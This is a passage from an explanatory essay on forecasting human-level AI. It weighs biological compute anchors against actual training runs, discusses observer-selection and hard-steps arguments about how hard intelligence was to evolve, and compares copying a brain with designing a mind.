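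It also means AI can be compared with two quite different biological figures. One is the amount of computing a brain does in a single lifetime, which corresponds to training a model whose design is already known. The other is the amount done in all the lifetimes through which evolution found the brain's design.

Erdil's figure for one lifetime, 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, is the brain's speed multiplied by about a billion seconds. He gets the speed by counting synapses. Each of the 10¹⁴ synapses fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he treats each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation:

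10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second ≈ 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The main uncertainty is whether one firing of a neuron does about as much computation as one operation on a chip. If processes inside the neuron also matter, the true figure could be much higher.

### Cotra's anchors and real training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used both kinds of figure to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept. If a certain amount of computing "trained" a human brain, the same amount might train a machine. There is more than one way to count the brain's training, so she used six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors.

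The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain performs while growing to adulthood. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Erdil's range, this is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that their brains did as much computing, on average, as the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median total was around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, that is about 3,000 FLOP/s per worm, or around ten for each of the roughly 300 neurons in the best-studied nematode species.

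Cotra's figure is close to the lowest total in the table above, although Shulman and Bostrom counted insects and she counted worms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates assume that simulating a neuron takes very little computation. With the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be about a million times higher.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. Most of the rest went to hypotheses between them, based on how much data it would take to train a neural network about as large as the brain. Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that the anchors, combined with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

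| Quantity | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM, a Google language model (2022) | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One human lifetime to about age 30 (Erdil) | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, a language model from xAI (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra's median) | About 10⁴¹ |

The figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, and among the largest published for a 2025 model. Developers have disclosed little about their 2026 training runs. The computing used in the largest runs has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would put the largest 2026 runs near 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By either figure, the largest runs are well above the computing of a human lifetime and about 14 powers of ten below the evolution anchor.

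GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of unrelated tasks after about 300 quadrillion times less computing than the evolution anchor, so a machine can become broad without anyone repeating evolution. The same may not be true of AGI, because today's models are still much worse than people at some things, and the missing abilities could take far more computing. Still, GPT-3's example makes the evolution anchor look far too high as a best guess. The lifetime figure looks too low to be enough, at least with current methods, since Grok 4 used between 50 and 5,000 times as much and its abilities are still uneven.

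The comparison makes engineers look a little more efficient than they are, because a training run leaves out the search for a good design. Suppose 100,000 researchers, with brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thought about AI without a break for ten years. That would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If ten million chips, each as powerful as one of those brains, also ran experiments for a year, they would add about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The total would still be about 300 billion times smaller than the evolution anchor.

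Part of the saving comes from better feedback. The number of offspring an animal leaves is roughly a single score for its entire genome. When engineers train a network, they calculate for every connection whether strengthening it slightly would improve the answer, which takes only about three times as much computation as producing the answer. Each round of training therefore gives a trillion pieces of feedback for a network with a trillion connections, although many are of little use.

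Another advantage language models have over evolution is that they learn from text written by people. Evolution had to produce creatures that could talk before there was anything to read. The models' low cost therefore shows how cheaply engineers can build a broad system in a world that already contains human minds, and nobody knows how much it would cost to build one without them.

### Yudkowsky's objection

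Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks that none of these biological numbers should influence a forecast. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his case as an imaginary conversation in which he also writes his opponents' lines. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He considers the comparison worthless because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people find this second comparison more convincing only because they know less about it.

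A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the same tasks in turn, but the reverse is not generally possible. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

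He argues more generally that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers had reached it by then, but human-level AI did not follow.

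Yudkowsky is especially scornful of estimates based on evolution, one of which he remembers as about 10⁴³ operations. He argues that using such a number assumes nobody will find a better way to make a mind than rerunning the history of animal life. Because knowledge tends to accumulate, the number was bound to be too high, and it made no sense to treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

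He was right about this. Training with calculated feedback needed so much less computing than evolution that broad models arrived with 17 powers of ten to spare. The comparison with electric power is less convincing. Researchers have repeatedly found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the computing used to train it increases, so computing has a fairly direct connection with what a model learns. The objection still applies to the exchange rate, because a graph of how language models improve doesn't show how many operations on a chip are equivalent to one firing of a synapse.

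Defenders of the anchors mostly accept that they are crude. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive. The evolution anchor makes more sense as an upper limit, which is consistent with broad models arriving far below it. But even this limit isn't completely reliable, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate environments and assumes that evolution on Earth wasn't unusually lucky.

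In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026), who had written about the dispute in 2022, compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. He finds that the choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a middle one barely changes the result. The large error was in the forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition. Epoch AI later estimated the actual gain at about 200% a year. Together with growth in computing, this made AI training about 10.7 times more effective each year, compared with about 3.6 times in Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

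Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and most forecasts have since moved in his direction. But he also expected progress to come from a new method that would make the calculations irrelevant, and so far the existing methods have mostly improved instead. Still, the episode supports one of Yudkowsky's main complaints, because the part of Cotra's model that went most wrong was the growth of human knowledge, and biology offers no evidence about that.

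### What birds and aeroplanes can show

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the most careful defence of the comparison with flight in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that the brain would be complicated, efficient and poorly understood even if building a mind were easy, because evolution produces such designs whether or not a simple one would work. He therefore rejects the common argument that these features mean AI must be far off.

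Even if a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain could do everything a person does, evolution probably would not have produced it. The larger brain would need about ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Training it for ten times as long would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be killed by predators. Millions of animals were already being tested by natural selection in every generation, so finding clever shortcuts took almost no extra testing. Many of the brain's instincts may also have evolved because they helped people survive and have children, and may add little to intelligence.

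Birds were just as mysterious to the people who built the first aeroplanes. Nineteenth-century observers couldn't explain how buzzards soared for miles without flapping. Aeroplanes worked anyway, without flapping wings or a bird's energy efficiency. Kokotajlo thinks the main obstacle was the engine's power relative to its weight. He and an assistant collected data on historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He argues that the Wright brothers' skill helps explain why they were first, but that engine progress explains why powered flight arrived in that decade.

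By analogy, the size of the network and the length of its training might be what matter most for AI. If so, human-level AI could arrive within a few years of AI matching the brain on both. More computing also makes the design problem easier. Similarly, an engine a hundred times as powerful could lift a very crude aircraft, though it still wouldn't make Leonardo's design fly.

The weak point is the choice of which quantity to compare. Kokotajlo says he suspected power-to-weight was the right one before he saw the data, but he was writing more than a century after the Wright brothers' flight. Somebody in 1880, in the position AI forecasters are in now, might have picked energy efficiency instead and expected a much longer wait. It is also unclear whether AI has passed the milestone. The largest training runs use more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, but Kimi K2, a large language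 model released in 2025, has about a trillion connection strengths, about a hundredth of the number of synapses in a human brain.

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a wider study of attempts to build things that nature already had. His criticism of other people's arguments is stronger than his positive case. He says that anyone who points to a special property of the brain must show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon. His example is the ability to learn from little data. An AI system that learned slowly might never run a company well, because conditions would change before it had enough experience. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't convinced by it. Language models have since become broad and useful while still learning from far more text than any person reads, so breadth didn't require this ability, though running a company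 still might.

### Why evolution's calendar doesn't carry over

The number of years evolution takes depends heavily on how quickly the creatures reproduce, so a billion years of evolution is not a direct measure of how hard minds are to make. Erdil notes that even a very valuable trait, such as resistance to an antibiotic, can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria in a laboratory. Three hundred generations take about six days for bacteria that divide every half hour, but 7,500 years for people, at 25 years per generation. The amount of selection could be similar in both cases.

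Evolution was also doing other things for most of that time, so we can't tell from the total how many years went into better learning and how many into shells, digestion and resistance to disease. Genes also don't carry what an animal learns during its life, so every generation had to start learning again from birth. An engineer can copy a trained network in minutes and begin the next experiment from the copy.

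Converting years of evolution into FLOP doesn't produce a date either. Grok 4's training run was about 14.3 powers of ten short of the evolution anchor. If effective computing grew 3.6 times a year, as Cotra and Davidson's forecasts implied, closing that gap would take about 26 years. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about 14. Neither rate is likely to last that long, because chips and electricity are limited, and better methods may mean that nobody ever needs to reach the anchor. The 12-year difference comes entirely from assumptions about what companies will spend and what researchers will discover, neither of which can be estimated from the fossil record.

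## Does our own existence bias the evidence from evolution?

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth can't by itself show that it evolves easily, as the evolutionary argument assumes. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

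This bias is an observation selection effect, which arises because observers can only study the world from places where observers exist. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, shows how large such a bias can be with a model of planetary disasters. If a disaster strikes a planet with probability P and then ends all life there with probability Q, the fraction of planets with observers that have the disaster in their past is

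P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Suppose half of all planets suffer the disaster and it is fatal nine times out of ten. Of every 100 planets, 50 escape it, 5 recover from it, and 45 have nobody left to study them. If the inhabitants of the other 55 pooled their fossil records, they would find the disaster on only 5 planets, or 9%, and think it much rarer than it is.

Most traits don't raise this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could easily have found themselves on a planet without bats or dolphins, so sonar's presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with civilisations, finding it on Earth should make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence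 on Earth doesn't obviously justify any such change.

The bias could also make estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution far too low. Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10⁴¹ FLOP covers the history of one planet. If only one in a million planets with life produces intelligence, engineers would have to simulate about a million planets to expect one success, which would raise the total to about 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

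Even an event with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and only the people it happened to could wonder about it. The visible universe has only about 10²² to 10²⁴ stars, far too few to make such an event likely, but many cosmologists take seriously the idea that the whole universe is vastly larger, or infinite.

### Two rules and a coin toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you learn that your room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

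The self-sampling assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the group you count yourself as part of. Here that is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails the chance was only 10 in 1000. So

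P(heads | rooms 1–10) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101 ≈ 99%

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves heads and tails equally likely.

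| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn the room | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| With self-indication | 1% | 50% |

Shulman's slides include an example that makes self-indication seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number after heads or a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Self-indication treats your existence as the same kind of evidence as the call. A critic can answer that people who don't get a call are still around to notice, while people who never exist can't notice anything.

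One problem with self-sampling is that its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the chance of heads stays at 50%. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, which Sandberg works through. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live, you are probably somewhere near the middle, so perhaps another 100 billion are still to come. With a steady population of nine billion people who each live a hundred years, those births would take only about 1,100 years. Some philosophers accept self-indication partly because it cancels this argument by giving extra weight to futures with more people.

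### Why self-indication favours easy evolution

If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as there would be if it evolved on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who starts out undecided between the two and accepts self-indication should therefore consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Biological evidence could hardly change this. If biologists found evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one in favour of easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts self-indication should be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is easy.

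The preference for easy evolution has limits. If intelligence always evolved quickly, most civilisations would find themselves on young planets, but humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence were very common, other civilisations would also probably have colonised the Earth or become visible to us by now. Self-indication favours explanations for their absence that still allow many civilisations at our stage, such as that travel between stars is impossible or that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Even someone who initially gave such explanations a 0.1% chance would end up preferring them to the idea that intelligence is rare.

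Computer simulations complicate this further. If simulated brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more people with our experiences than evolution ever did. Under the self-indication assumption, each of us should then be nearly certain of being simulated. The number of observers would depend mainly on those civilisations' computing power. A few civilisations could spread out and use most of the available resources, so intelligence could be some powers of ten rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

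The main objection is that such a strong conclusion about biology shouldn't follow from almost no biological evidence. Self-indication similarly requires anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like them to be certain that they live in one. Some defenders accept that, and for them the evolutionary argument has a firm basis. But they would have reached almost the same conclusion about intelligence whatever the fossils had been like, so it is hard to call this evidence from evolution.

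### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under self-sampling alone, a fact is informative only if a civilisation could have failed to find it. People were bound to find intelligence, and every earlier trait it requires, among their own ancestors, but they might not have found them anywhere else. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore good evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

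The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless developed large central nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. Our lineage split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago, and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that considers elephants comparable to the non-human great apes.

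Their most striking example is Betty, a captive crow who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend the twigs they use as tools. So Betty may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing a solution, though adapting a habit still takes some intelligence.

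These animals make it unlikely that flexible learning or tool use was the great obstacle on the way to human intelligence, at least once a planet has simple nervous systems. However, the evidence has several gaps.

- An octopus may behave cleverly by means of a brain design that could never have developed into anything like a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a design to that of a chess program.
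- All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, and extraordinary luck could lie in that inheritance. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once. Biologists have since argued about whether comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, evolved neurons separately. If they did, neurons are less likely to have been a piece of extraordinary luck.
- The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the lineages' common ancestor already had.

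The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. People have driven many animals to extinction and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the last stretch of its evolution being very hard.

Shulman sees three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. There may instead be one very unlikely step between clever animals and people. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the luck came early and benefited all its clever descendants.

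### Carter's argument and the locks

The timing of evolution also remains useful evidence under self-sampling. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared after roughly half of the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable forever. He had no estimate from biology, so the answer might have been a million years or a number of years with hundreds of digits. Only a small part of that range is near ten billion years, and Carter saw no reason to expect the average to fall there, since he assumed that biology and the physics of stars were unrelated.

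If intelligence took much less time to evolve, on average, than the Sun's lifetime, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that the average time was probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it rather late in the time available. On this reasoning, our late arrival suggests that we are a rare exception.

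Carter's explanation was that intelligence requires one or more hard steps, which are transitions expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, studied how such steps would be spaced, using an illustration that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, with no memory of earlier attempts. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Many people try, each has one hour to open all five, and you hear only about those who succeed.

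In one successful run, the times from shortest to longest might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The first two probably belong to the two easiest locks, but you couldn't tell which of the other three belongs to the 100-hour lock. Anyone who spent long on a hard lock ran out of time, so you never heard about them. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

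A short derivation shows why. Suppose each hard step i has a constant, very small chance λᵢ of happening per year once the step before it is complete. The chance that the first step is complete by time t is then about λ₁t. For n steps that have to happen in order,

P(all n complete by t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

The n! appears because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. To find the chance for planets that succeed before they become uninhabitable at time T, divide this by the same expression with T in place of t:

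P(complete by t | complete by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

All the λs cancel, so the dates of hard steps contain almost no information about how hard each step was, though they contain some about how many there were.

Carter's figure of ten billion years was too high, because the Sun is brightening and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable long before it dies. Hanson assumed the Earth would stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more years, which makes t about 4.5 billion years and T about 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ is 0.216. Hanson's published figure is 21%, which matches 4.4 billion years out of 5.5.

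| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as people did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. That limit is rather soft, since events with a one-in-five chance are common, and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would allow about thirteen steps. The model provides much stronger evidence against a history with hundreds of hard steps, in which evolution was sped up by luck at every stage.

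### Where the difficulty could be

People and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was completed recently, when people appeared. The other six would be scattered at random over 4,500 million years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last six million is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. So there has probably been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, as Shulman and Bostrom say.

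Timing is much less informative about the longer period since the ancestor we share with octopuses. The same calculation gives a 55% chance of at least one further hard step in the last 560 million years. Ruling out great difficulty between early nervous systems and clever animals therefore depends on the convergent evolution of cleverness in octopuses and crows. Timing complements this evidence by limiting what can have happened after the split from chimpanzees.

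Both kinds are still consistent with one hard step near the end, and one could be enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Because the λs cancel, the dates would look the same whether that step takes ten billion years on average or 10¹⁰⁰ years.

Hard steps in the distant past should matter less to engineers, who can skip most of life's early history. Shulman points out that engineers can also study and dissect animal nervous systems. He adds that if the last stretch of evolution before humans was easy, human-level AI may follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning.

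Evidence from timing can also fail to reveal some kinds of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems appear quickly on every planet with life, but most are of a kind that can't support high intelligence, and the first kind to appear keeps out all others. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would show no delay. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step, unlike the "try-try" steps in Carter's model, where repeated attempts are possible until one succeeds.

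Another complication is that a catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, might wipe out every creature with some important innovation, so that evolution has to start that step again. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include such setbacks. Steps that catastrophes can undo tend to come in quick succession on successful planets, because a longer wait between steps gives a catastrophe more time to strike. There may therefore have been more hard steps than Carter's model allows, including in the recent past. Shulman and Bostrom also considered this objection, but thought the effect would be much weaker at plausible rates of catastrophe.

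In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and three colleagues put Carter's original argument into a Bayesian model. They used the dates of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and started with very broad assumptions about how long each takes on average. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. The dates support the first part of that conclusion, but the "many powers of ten" must come mostly from the broad starting assumptions, because once a step is hard, we can't tell from its date how hard it is.

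### Did the Earth take a long time to become suitable?

Carter thought it hard to imagine anything that could have greatly delayed our arrival if intelligence were easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reply that earth scientists can think of many possible causes of delay. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major transition may have happened fairly soon after the environment first allowed it.

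Oxygen is their main example. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when microbes that release it during photosynthesis changed the atmosphere. In the published version of *A reassessment*, Mills and colleagues use the highest permanent settlements to estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so a civilisation based on combustion couldn't have started much earlier either.

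This greatly changes Carter's calculation. If the period suitable for people began 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left, people appeared about a quarter of the way through it. That isn't suspiciously late, so there is no coincidence to explain. But this timing doesn't show that the final step was easy, because a single hard step would also happen that early on 27% of the planets where it happened at all.

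The other half of their case concerns transitions that seem to have happened only once. Believers in hard steps usually take this as a sign that the transitions were very improbable. Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. A transition can also look unique because the other lineages that made it died out and left no trace. Or the first lineage to make it may have taken all the niches, or changed the environment so much that nothing could repeat it. For example, once oxygen had filled the air, life could no longer begin as it had the first time.

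One of their examples shows how easily scientists could miss a second case. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic parts more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the event had happened twice.

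Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-step model, and two of its supporters have replied to them. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the transitions might have had to wait until the environment allowed it, but objects that this doesn't explain their timing. The gaps between major transitions are similar in length to each other and to the billion or so years the Earth has left. Both similarities would be expected if there were many hard steps, but Hanson thinks the second would be a remarkable coincidence if there were none.

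The similar gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues put the shortest gap between their five candidates at 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion, or about two to three times as long. When steps happen at random times, the longest of four gaps is no more than three times the shortest in only about one case in ten. But the candidates may look this regular partly because several researchers required wide spacing and dropped transitions that came too close together.

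Hanson's other objection is that something must explain why the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations which expand visibly through space arise about once per million galaxies. If every step up to now was easy, getting from our present stage to that one must be very improbable. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien civilisations don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a fair explanation for why we haven't detected faint radio signals, but a weaker one for why we haven't seen civilisations large enough to transform whole galaxies.

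Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position, in which hard steps occurred but the planet then needed time to respond. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared about half a billion years before the air filled with it, and complex cells appeared at least a billion years before large animals. During such delays the next step can't happen. If the delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last of n steps is

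⟨tₙ⟩ = (nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and assumes that people appeared 80% of the way through. With no delays, the best fit is four hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three. One of these steps is the appearance of people. Watson's candidates for the one or two earlier steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells.

Astronomers may be able to test these views. Most planets that have life and stay habitable long enough should develop oxygen-rich air if there are no hard steps, but almost none will if Watson is right about photosynthesis. Some chemical processes produce oxygen without life, so he recommends looking for methane as well. The two gases destroy each other, so finding both would mean that something keeps replacing them.

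Such a discovery would have little bearing on AI, since engineers need neither photosynthesis nor complex cells. The last step matters much more to them, but there is little evidence about it. Watson counts it as unlikely because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues note that tool use, problem solving and social learning all exist in other animals, and that early humans may have eliminated their closest rivals. Biologists have only one planet to study, so it is hard to see how they could decide between these views.

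Language models provide some evidence without this bias, because people would exist whether or not the models worked. The models can write proofs and programs, which no ape can do, and engineers found their basic design without searching through anything like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. This makes it less likely that such abilities require a design that could be found only by extraordinary luck, although the models had human writing to learn from.

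## Is it easier to copy a brain than to design a mind?

The human brain is a working example of a human-level mind, so one way to build such a mind is to copy a brain. Some careful forecasters used to think this would be quicker than designing a mind, because design seemed to require a theory of intelligence, which nobody had, and copying didn't. That argument is much weaker now, mainly because people built language models without such a theory.

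### The case for copying

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires knowing what structure each piece has and how its parts respond to signals, but not why it has that structure. Someone would have to record the brain's low-level details and find the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If those were right, memory, language and judgement should come with them, just as an old program runs on an emulated computer even if the emulator's author doesn't know how the program works.

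Since his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", Hanson has compared designing a mind to rewriting old software for a new machine, and copying a brain to writing an emulator. Rewriting the software requires understanding all of it, while writing an emulator requires understanding only the old machine. He also expects brain cells to be easier to model than their chemistry suggests. A cell that processes signals has to keep them separate from everything else going on inside it, so a model should be able to ignore most of the rest.

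Copying also starts from something that works. A designer can spend decades on a method that proves too limited, whereas a sufficiently good copy of a brain should do what the brain does. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, compares this to stealing a technology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up. Better lockpicks would produce nothing useful for years, until the lock opened and the whole technology became available at once. If emulation is like that, its lack of useful results so far is only weak evidence that it is far away.

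The last attraction of copying is that people can track progress on each step: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. The roadmap estimates that running the model in real time would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if simple models of firing neurons are good enough, 10²² if it has to follow electrical activity along each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ if it also has to include the cell's metabolism. At the pace Shulman and Bostrom used, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, the highest of these would arrive 47 years after the lowest. That is a wide range, but in 2008 nobody could draw up even a rough list like this for designed AI.

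Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one answer. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI authors did. These figures measure only how seriously each group took the idea, because the question didn't ask which approach would succeed first.

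### Hanson's slow forecast for designed AI

Emulation could be easier than people think and still arrive after designed AI. Hanson therefore needed a reason to expect designed AI to be slow, and he got one by asking roughly fifteen AI researchers how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that they generally answered less than 10%, with about half the answers between 5% and 10%.

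Hanson trusts researchers' estimates of past progress more than their forecasts, because they know what their field has done better than what it will do. If a subfield covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability every twenty years, it needs 200 years to cover all of it, and at 5% it needs 400. In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson therefore estimates two to four centuries for the typical subfield. He expects brain emulation to be possible within about a century, so he concludes that it will come first.

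Hanson doesn't expect brain emulations (ems) to stay ahead of designed AI for long in calendar time. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is about twenty doublings, and he thinks AI research speeds up when the economy does. An em economy that doubled every month, roughly the rate he expects, would complete twenty doublings in under two years. On this view, ems would do most of the work that leads to designed AI.

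The estimate depends heavily on progress staying steady. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in the past twenty years and then doubles its pace every twenty years. It will cover another 20% in the next two decades and 40% in the two after that, and finish after about 48 years instead of 180. Starting from 5%, it will take about 66 years instead of 380. Reports conflict on whether Hanson's experts saw progress speeding up. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts four who thought it was getting faster, three who thought it was steady and two who thought it was slowing. According to two other AI Impacts pages, only one saw any acceleration. Either way, so few responses are weak evidence for a forecast covering centuries.

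Progress in a typical subfield is also the wrong measure if one method can advance many subfields together. Hanson's list included natural language processing and analogical reasoning. Text prediction has since taken over most of the first and much of the second, and neither seems to have centuries to go. Robotic grasping, also on his list, fits his forecast better, as Figure's trials in people's homes show. His method assumed that general ability would require slow progress in one specialty after another, which is how AI research was organised when he asked.

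### Sandberg's model

The most explicit attempt to date the arrival of emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each of which works as follows:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrical activity and usually land within a level or so of it. The level determines the computing speed required, C.
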